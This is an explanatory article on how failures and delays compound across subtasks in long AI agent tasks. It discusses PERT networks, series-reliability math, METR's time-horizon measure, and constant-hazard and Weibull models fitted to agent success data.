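# Compounding Subtask Failures and Delays as a Limit on Long AI Agent Tasks

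## What does it mean to treat an agent's task as a network of subtasks?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser. People now give agents software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such projects have many parts, any of which can go wrong or run late. Some parts depend on the results of others, so a fault or delay in one can spread. Engineers have long used mathematics to analyse this problem in machines and in large construction and defence projects. Much of that mathematics also applies to agents, though some of its assumptions fit them badly.

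*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research non-profit METR, describes an agent as a model plus a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands on a computer, returns the output to the model and prompts it for the next move. A step is one such action or model call, and a run is one attempt at the whole task.

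### Subtasks and how they join

A subtask is a part of the task with its own result, which other parts may need before they can start. It may take one step or several hundred, and how to divide a task into subtasks is partly a matter of choice. One of METR's eight-hour tasks is to make a Python program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, using code for graphics chips, without losing any of its functions. One engineer might divide that into three subtasks (find the slow parts, rewrite them, check that the outputs still match) and another into thirty. The success rate for each subtask depends on the division. If a subtask that succeeds 95% of the time is split into two equal halves, each half must succeed about 97.5% of the time to keep the combined rate at 95%.

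To draw the network, write each subtask as a box and run an arrow from it to every subtask that needs its result. Three patterns make up most drawings:

- A chain is a single row of boxes. B waits for A, and C waits for B.
- Parallel branches begin where several arrows leave one box. The subtasks at the far ends all need the same earlier result but do not need each other, so they can run at the same time.
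- A merge point is a box where several arrows arrive. Work there cannot start until the slowest branch has finished.

*Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978) traces the practice of analysing projects as networks to two efforts in 1957 and 1958. James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed the critical path method, and the US Navy's Special Projects Office developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which became famous through the Polaris missile programme. A PERT planner estimates three durations for each activity: optimistic, most likely and pessimistic. Simple formulas turn these into an average and a spread. The planner then finds the critical path, which is the path through the network with the largest total of average durations, and takes that total as the project's expected completion time.

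The exact completion time is the largest sum of durations along any path from start to end. When durations are random, this sum is random too, and a different path may be the longest each time. PERT's shortcut of choosing one path in advance gives dates that are too early, mostly because of merge bias, the extra expected delay where branches meet.

PERT models only time, and it assumes that every activity eventually finishes. To find the chance that the whole project succeeds, we need reliability theory, the branch of engineering that calculates how likely a system is to fail from how likely its parts are to fail. With both theories, we can ask how likely it is that everything in a network of subtasks succeeds and how long the network will take to complete.

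Sullivan and Hayya state that network models assume the planner knows all the activities beforehand and that the duration of one activity doesn't affect the duration of another. The network also usually has no loops, so work never returns to an earlier point. Agent tasks fit none of these assumptions well. An agent often learns what the work consists of only by doing it, and a failed test sends it back to code it had treated as finished. The same model usually does all the subtasks, so a weakness that harms one may well harm the next. The simple network is a starting point, and much of what is interesting about agents is how their work departs from it.

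### A project with six subtasks

Suppose an agent has to write a small program in three modules. It plans the program, builds the modules in parallel (the scaffold starts three copies of the model), then joins the modules and tests the result.

| Subtask | Waits for | Hours | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | nothing | 1 | 0.95 |
| Module A | Plan | 3 or 5, equally likely | 0.95 |
| Module B | Plan | 3 or 5, equally likely | 0.95 |
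| Module C | Plan | 3 or 5, equally likely | 0.95 |
| Integrate | Modules A, B and C | 2 | 0.95 |
| Test | Integrate | 1 | 0.95 |

The numbers are invented, and they are round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. Times are in hours of the agent's running time. In the simplest version of the example, the subtasks' outcomes are independent, and the run succeeds only if all six subtasks succeed.

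This task contains all three patterns. Planning opens three branches, the branches merge at integration, and integration and testing form a short chain. Each module takes 4 hours on average, so the expected amount of computing to be paid for is 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 16 hours. Three paths lead from start to end, one through each module, and each averages 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8 hours. A planner who looked only at averages would therefore schedule 8 hours for the task. The actual completion time is 1 + max(A, B, C) + 2 + 1, where A, B and C are the hours the modules take.

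### The time horizon

Researchers don't have a table like this for real agents doing real work, but they do have many results on whole tasks. Most come from METR, which sorts tasks by how long they take people. Tasks that take a person longer usually have more separate steps to get right, so human time can roughly stand in for the number of subtasks.

METR's central measure is the time horizon, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define most clearly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Let p(t) be an agent's average chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals 0.5, and the 80% time horizon is the t at which it equals 0.8. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' capabilities relevant to AI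 research are also getting harder to measure.

To estimate a horizon, METR starts with tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest take up to 30 hours. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.

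The agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study), and each run counts as a success or a failure with nothing in between. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the curve gives 80% success on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to what Kwa and colleagues found, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Because h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) made this point in a January note on the measure's limits, adding that better results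 on very long tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon.

A 50% success rate at a given task length can also combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Differences between tasks therefore account for much of what looks like chance in the curve.

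The human task times are rough estimates. METR's set has since grown to 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a usable timing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that such estimates are more common among the longest tasks, which now matter most. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included them and got horizons 28–47% longer, but the pace of growth changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It is reasonable to trust the trend and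 to treat any single horizon as accurate to within a factor of about two.

### Human time, steps and clock time

METR's January note defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The hours therefore measure a person's work, and the most common mistake is to take a ten-hour horizon to mean ten hours of an agent working alone. An MIT Technology Review article called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

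METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent often writes in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error, and it has less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary so much with the company that hosts the model and the details of the scaffold.

Steps are another unit, and their number depends on the agent. One agent may take twenty steps to finish a task that takes a human an hour, while another takes two hundred, and a single step may be a one-line command or a long program. Converting a failure rate per step into a failure rate per hour of human time therefore requires counting the steps.

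Suppose that a person would need the same hours as the agent for each subtask in the six-subtask project. Working alone, that person has to build the modules one after another, so the human time is the total across all branches, about 16 hours, although no path through the network averages more than 8 hours. A 16-hour chain and a wide 16-hour network have the same length on METR's scale, but a team of agents could finish the wide network much sooner.

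Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the horizon calculation does not include the time the AI takes. Horizons are therefore evidence about the chance of success, but they provide almost no evidence about completion time or delays.

### A thousand one-hour problems

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide up the problems and finish in about an hour. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way. METR intends its tasks to be coherent pieces of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. Its example of a real multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

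METR cares here about whether later work depends on earlier work. In the pile of problems, a wrong answer to number 12 doesn't affect number 13, and anyone who spots the error can redo that problem alone. An agent with a one-hour horizon would get roughly half of the pile right if the problems resembled METR's tasks. In the debugging job, a wrong guess in the first hour can waste the next five hours.

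Even subtasks that don't need each other's results can be linked by a requirement that all of them succeed. If a customer will accept the thousand answers only when all of them are correct, each added problem lowers the chance of acceptance. But a task is long in METR's sense because its subtasks depend on each other for inputs, not because all of them must succeed.

This also limits what the horizon data can show. METR selected for work that is hard to split up, so its results describe chain-like tasks better than divisible ones. Its model case, a debugging job in which each repair reveals the next problem, fits very poorly with PERT's assumption that the planner knows every activity in advance. The six-subtask project is partly divisible. Three people could write the modules separately, but only after someone has planned them, and the modules are of little use until someone has integrated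 them.

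## How fast does success fall when every subtask must succeed?

In the six-subtask project, planning succeeds in 95% of runs. Module A succeeds in 95% of those, which leaves 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90% of all runs. Each further subtask fails in 5% of the remaining runs, so all six subtasks succeed in 0.95^6, or about 73.5%, of runs, and the project fails more than a quarter of the time.

In general, suppose that a task needs n subtasks to succeed, and that subtask i succeeds with probability pᵢ when the earlier ones have succeeded. Then:

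P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the subtasks are independent, pᵢ is the success rate of subtask i on its own. The arrows in the network do not affect this product. Six subtasks in a single chain have the same 73.5% chance of success as the project with three parallel modules, although the chain takes longer.

Engineers call this the series model. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces it to the V-1 missile team of the Second World War, which built on a theory by Eric Pieruschka. It is sometimes called Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, gives two main conditions for using the model: the system must fail as soon as one part fails, and the parts must be independent of each other at least until that first failure. They need not be independent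 afterward, because the run has already failed.

### How many steps can an agent complete?

The same rule applies to single steps, and there are many more of those. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 0.99^100 = 0.366 chance of getting 100 in a row right. To find the number of steps H that an agent completes at a success rate s, set p^H = s and solve for H:

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 when p = 0.999. When errors are rare, the number of steps at 50% success is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps.

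*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, usually read as bad news about long tasks, to argue that once accuracy is already high, small improvements in it greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 90.0% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step to the 50% length. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds almost eight steps, and going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347.

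Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how task length can grow exponentially while scores on short tests seem to level off. Doubling the 50% length from one step to two requires per-step accuracy to rise from 50% to 70.7%. Doubling it from 32 steps to 64 requires a rise from 97.9% to 98.9%, and the next doubling requires only about half a percentage point more. These later gains would look like stagnation on a test of single steps.

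This point about units is sound, but it doesn't predict how fast agents will improve. Each doubling requires the agent to make half as many errors as before, and the formula doesn't show how hard that is. It does show that a flattening score on short tasks is poor evidence that progress on long ones is about to stop.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the product rule over from steps to human time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, however far it has already got. Success then falls by half over every stretch of length h:

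P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% time horizon. The formula is the product rule with very small steps. If an hour of work contains m steps and each succeeds with probability p, then a t-hour task succeeds with probability p^(mt), and h is the task length at which that probability is one half.

Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work may still fail at two days' work because it must succeed on both days. If its half-life is one day, it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The predicted chance of success also doesn't depend on how we divide up the task. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing a 60-minute task, whether we treat the task as one piece, six 10-minute pieces, or a 20-minute piece and forty 1-minute pieces.

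Ord tested the idea on the results of Kwa and colleagues. He drew exponential curves over their plots for six agents. These fitted better than METR's logistic curves for some agents and worse for others, and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. He also compared the time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, at two success rates. Its horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the second to the first is about 0.25, while a constant hazard would give ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. Ord judged the difference to be within the noise.

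Neither test is strong. Ord ran no formal statistical comparison and called his results "merely suggestive". The ratio also depends on the curve METR fits. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve can cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Those changes could move the ratio across Ord's 0.32.

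The two curves are also hard to tell apart in the middle of the range, where most of the data lie. For the earlier example of an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the logistic curve gives 80% success on one-hour tasks and Ord's gives 84%. On 16-hour tasks they give 20% and 6%, and on 64-hour tasks they give 6% and about 0.0015%. The choice of curve therefore matters most for long tasks, where researchers have the least evidence. In a February 2026 update to the essay, Ord accepted Gus Hamilton's new analysis that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

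The constant-hazard model is still useful for estimating the effect of stricter success targets. This table uses an invented half-life of 10 hours. The last column gives Ord's rounded estimates, which assume the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025.

| Required success rate | Task length as a share of the half-life | With a 10-hour half-life | Delay behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
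| 50% | 1 | 10 hours | none |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours | 1 year |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours | 2 years |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 9 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds | 6 years |

Faster doubling would shorten the delays in proportion but wouldn't change the second column. Under this model, an agent that can do a long day's work at 50% reliability can do only nine minutes of work at 99% reliability.

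### The argument that long outputs must fail

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a much more sweeping conclusion from the product rule, that autoregressive language models are "doomed". These models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each new token as input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) argued that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer would contain an error more than 86% of the time. His slide described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

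LeCun's argument doesn't require errors to be independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Suppose that, when all earlier tokens are correct, the chance of an unrecoverable error at each token is at least some fixed ε > 0. Then the chance that an n-token answer is correct is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. This holds even if the errors depend on each other and their chances vary from token to token. LeCun also had a reason to expect such a minimum, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model might receive, always leaving some unfamiliar.

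*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. It finds that no model reached perfect reliability per step on any non-trivial task, and infers that every model's success rate must fall below any fixed target on a long enough task.

That inference requires the risk of a fatal error at each step to stay above some fixed level, not just above zero. Suppose the risk is 1/4 at step 2, 1/9 at step 3, 1/16 at step 4 and so on. Every step after the first carries some risk, but the risks shrink fast enough that the chance of surviving them all never falls below one half. Even when the risk does have a floor, the argument doesn't establish how long a task must be before failure becomes likely. With one unrecoverable error per million tokens, the chance of success falls to 50% at about 693,000 tokens.

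Agents now complete day-long software projects that involve far more than 69 tokens, the length at which a 1% error rate per token would cut the chance of success to about half. Either unrecoverable errors are extremely rare or the formula describes agents badly. When LeCun made the argument, readers could easily have taken it as a forecast of what models would never do.

### What the formula assumes

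The simple form of LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate is fixed, no later step repairs an earlier error, errors are independent, and every step is necessary. Miranda (2026) lists the first three assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and says the "algebra is fine". The dispute is over whether the assumptions hold for the systems people use.

The error rate may not stay fixed during a task. Ord now expects risk to decline as a task goes on, while Sinha and colleagues found in experiments that some models made more errors later in a run.

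The assumption that errors can't be repaired suits a finished text better than an agent's work. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states as an axiom that adding tokens to a wrong output never brings it closer to a right one. But an agent can run a test, see that it fails and replace the faulty line, which then remains only in the record of the run and not in the program. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) similarly argued that if a language model usually predicts the next token well, software around it could check for errors, go back and try something else. They were more worried that training might fail to produce a good predictor, because no amount of checking would then recover a good plan.

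The assumption that subtasks fail independently matters more as the number of subtasks grows. If six subtasks each succeed 95% of the time, all six succeed in at least 70% of runs, because at least one fails in at most 6 × 5% = 30% of runs. All six succeed in at most 95% of runs, which happens if they always fail together. Independence would give 73.5%, near the bottom of that range. For 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the range is 0% to 99%, and independence would give 36.6%.

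*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the product rule by giving agents subtasks that use software interfaces, both separately and joined into chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks on average, so the product rule predicts that it would pass about 35% of chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on. The paper attributes the rest to correlated performance, meaning that a model that handles the early subtasks in a chain tends to handle the later ones too.

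*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their mistakes. That can't fully explain the gap, because the product rule already treats a run as lost after its first failure. To fall below the product, an agent has to do worse on later parts even when the earlier ones seem to have gone well. The long tasks may be harder per step, or early work may contain flaws that the grader of a short task would miss.

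*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right. The product of the subtask success rates is the first figure to compute, and if the measured success rate is far from it, that is a reason to look for shared causes, repairs or lenient grading.

### When some parts can fail

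The remaining assumption, that every step is necessary, is false for most tokens, since a clumsy synonym rarely ruins a report. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5–10% of tokens are "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and that errors in other tokens become very rare as context builds up. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always correct, the whole answer is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 were key, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

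If key tokens make up a constant share of the text, however, success still declines exponentially, only more slowly. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis supported by other people's findings, and they haven't fitted it to data on a single benchmark.

A task can also succeed when some whole subtasks fail. Suppose an agent has to check ten sources, and each check succeeds 95% of the time. The chance of success is 60% if the customer needs all ten, but 98.8% if any eight are enough.

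At the far end from the series model is a task with several alternative routes, of which only one has to work. It fails only if every route fails, so we multiply the chances of failure instead of the chances of success:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Reliability engineers call this a parallel system, which can be confused with work done at the same time. The three modules in the six-subtask project run at the same time, but they are in series for reliability because the project needs all of them.

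Now suppose module C has two possible designs, each with an independent 95% chance of working, and the agent can tell which one works. The module then fails only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and the project's chance of success rises from 73.5% to 0.95^5 × 0.9975 = 77.2%. More designs for module C would add almost nothing, because the chance that the other five subtasks all succeed is only 77.4%.

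## Does the risk of failure stay constant as tasks get longer?

Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent that completes 50% of four-hour tasks should complete 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of 16-hour tasks. In METR's data, agents do better than the model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter tasks.

The test is indirect because METR scores each run only as a success or a failure, and the fits don't use when a run went wrong. A low hazard rate between hour four and hour five means the agent does nearly as well on five-hour tasks as on four-hour ones. Those are different tasks, so the agent may have found the five-hour ones easy for their length.

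### The Weibull curve

Statisticians who study how long patients or machines survive have a standard curve for risks that change over time, called the Weibull curve. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, it is:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter k controls how the hazard rate changes with task length. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate rises when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. With k = 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter.

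Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's results in January and found k below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Hamilton repeated the analysis in February with newer data and got similar results. Better models had lower hazard rates overall, but k had no clear link to a model's size or accuracy. Progress seems to have lowered the risk of failure at every task length without changing how quickly that risk falls as tasks get longer.

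Two other results are consistent with that. METR tested several curves on held-out tasks and got the best predictions by giving every model the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than separate ones on nearly all their measures.

Ord writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's analysis changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would prove little, because a Weibull curve includes the constant-hazard curve as a special case and so always fits at least as well. Ord describes the models' values as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the 0.6 to 0.9 range Hamilton gives for the best models. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 is large for strict success targets.

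The human figure is less reliable than the others. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fail later. But METR reports that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If such failures are as common on short tasks as on long ones, they flatten the curve and lower k. The fitted value of k = 0.37 also implies, implausibly, that a professional who completes half of 10-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than half a second.

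### Strict success targets

The Weibull curve gives the horizon at any success rate q:

horizon at q = h × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

This table applies it to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and adds METR's logistic curve with a slope β of 1.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 0.32 | 0.0145 | 9 minutes |
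| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.0091 | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.0009 | 31 seconds |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.0101 | 6 minutes |

The Weibull and logistic curves give time horizons that differ by about a factor of two at 80% success and by more than a factor of ten at 99%. The exact gap depends on the fitted slopes. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic one.

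We can't tell from the data whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven, with a slight overall preference for the logistic. METR's test on held-out tasks also gave the two curves similar errors. The curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible description of how agents fail, but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

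For long tasks, the Weibull and logistic curves are much closer to each other than to the constant-hazard curve. In the earlier example of an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 20% success on 16-hour tasks, the same as the logistic curve, and about 3% on 64-hour tasks, roughly half the logistic figure. Constant hazard gives 6% on 16-hour tasks and almost zero on 64-hour tasks.

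The logistic curve also implies a falling hazard rate. With β = 1, the rate at length t is 1/(h + t), so for this agent it falls from 0.25 per hour at the start to 0.125 at four hours and 0.05 at sixteen. Under either curve, then, success falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts.

Choosing between them at high required success rates would take far more data. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

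Even existing estimates depend heavily on a few failures at very easy tasks. METR tested this by changing the results for Claude Opus 4.6 to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result had become worse. The failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted logistic curve unusually shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply.

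### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

The hazard rate can fall across a set of tasks even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Hamilton's encouraging conclusion about long runs, that models "get better over time", therefore doesn't follow from the low values of k alone.

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 on half of its tasks and 0.80 on the other half. Within any one task, the risk of failure is the same at every step.

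| Steps in the task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Constant hazard, matched at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 51% | 51% |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 41% | 26% |
| 40 | 67% | 0.01% | 33% | 7% |

Most early failures are on hard tasks, so the surviving runs are increasingly on easy ones. The average risk of failure is 10.5% at the first step, 3.0% among runs that have survived ten steps, and 1.3% among those that have survived twenty. A Weibull curve drawn through the average success rates at 10 and 20 steps has k = 0.37, the same as Hamilton's value for people. The exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a simple mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a k as low as any in Hamilton's results.

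A mixture can also produce METR's logistic curve. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard rate r, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. Averaging success over all the tasks gives:

P(success) = average of e^(−rt) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with β = 1. So Ord's model could be correct for each task while the logistic curve is correct for the whole collection.

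METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how often an agent succeeds on them. A GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If each run were a coin flip, all six runs of a task would have the same result for only about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, every run had the same result, whereas METR's type of curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent.

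These results show a mixture, but they don't show that the risk is constant within each task. An agent may always fail a task because it lacks a required skill, in which case the number of steps hardly matters. It may also become more or less reliable as it works. Determining whether the risk stays constant within a task requires evidence from inside individual runs.

The average success rate in the table can mislead someone planning a particular project. When projects grow from 10 steps to 20 of the same kind, the average falls from 51% to 41%. But the product rule still applies to each project, so an easy one falls from 90% to 82% and a hard one from 11% to 1%.

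#### Differences in difficulty and errors in task times

Researchers disagree about how to account for these differences. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) modelled each task's difficulty as the average for its length plus a random deviation. Under this model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

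Commenters who work with METR replied that its curve already includes the easy and hard tasks at each length, so its 80% horizon should be close to the one for random tasks. One of them, a statistician, had used a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss had treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that METR's figure was not an estimate for tasks of average difficulty, but did not accept that it described random tasks either. If much of the apparent variation in difficulty comes from bad time estimates, Moss's figure for random tasks looks too pessimistic. The exchange also shows that the choice of statistical model can change an 80% horizon by more than a factor of ten.

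Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans can also lower k. If METR labels a two-hour task as an eight-hour one, an easy task ends up among the long ones, which flattens the success curve. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the task times, seeing how the results changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the Weibull estimate of the 50% horizon by 39% and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, which corresponds to k rising from about 0.5 to about 0.66. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but the result suggests that timing errors explain some, but not all, of the apparent fall in the hazard rate.

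#### A more uniform set of problems

If differences between tasks explain much of the falling hazard rate, the rate should be closer to constant on a more uniform set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) provides a partial test, using 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that people solve partly by programming. The paper measures each problem's length by the geometric mean of the five fastest human solving times.

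For each AI system, they sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted a constant-hazard curve to each group's average success rate. The median R², the share of variation the curve explained, was 0.92 across 22 systems. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

They also fitted the curve without forcing it to start at 100% for a task of zero length. If the hazard rate were falling, a constant-hazard curve fitted this way would usually start below 100%. The median starting point was 106%, so these problems show no sign of a falling hazard rate.

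This evidence is suggestive at best. Six data points are too few to distinguish well between curves, and Holmes and Schmitt left out groups in which a system solved nothing. They also note that a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight, whereas the argument for constant hazard fits tasks made of many similar steps. Still, the result matches what the mixture explanation predicts and is a reason not to treat k = 0.6 as a property of agents in general.

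### Can success fall faster than the product rule predicts?

*Beyond pass@1* concludes that, as tasks get longer, success falls faster than it would under a constant hazard, where every step carries the same independent risk. The study tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs.

The paper's average success rates don't support that conclusion. The paper assumes that medium tasks are about twice as long for an agent as short ones, and long tasks four times as long, and the table does the same. The last column shows the average of ten predictions, one for each model, calculated with the product rule. Averaging the models' success rates before applying the rule would make the predicted decline too steep.

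| Human time | Observed average success | Prediction from the overall average | Average of the ten models' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | | |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 33.9% | 45.6% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | | |

The observed success rate is slightly below the average of the models' predictions on medium tasks and above it on long tasks. On the longest tasks, the success rate stops falling. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the product rule predicts.

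The paper supports its claim with two models. The first, Qwen3 30B, is one of the two exceptions and fell short of its prediction on long tasks. The second, Mistral Nemo, succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks, below the predicted 28.6%, but it also succeeded on 12.1% of long tasks, above the 8.2% predicted by the product rule.

The result depends on how we measure task length. If we measure it in human time, the groups are further apart than the paper's multiples of two and four, so the observed decline would look slower still. If we measure it in steps, the multiples are reasonable for software, where the paper's examples take about 4–6 steps for a short task, 8–15 for a medium one and 15–25 for a long one. But some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes take an agent only 4–8 tool calls. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, document processing fell only from 0.74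 to 0.71 between the shortest and longest tasks, while software fell from 0.90 to 0.44. Averages over all three kinds of work don't show this difference.

#### Correlated errors

The paper attributes the steep decline to positively correlated errors, but positive correlation works in the opposite direction. For two steps A and B:

P(both succeed) = P(A succeeds) × P(B succeeds) + covariance

If two steps tend to fail together, their outcomes have positive covariance, and the chance that both succeed is higher than the product of their separate chances of success. The same is true of longer chains when a shared factor, such as the difficulty of the task, affects all the steps.

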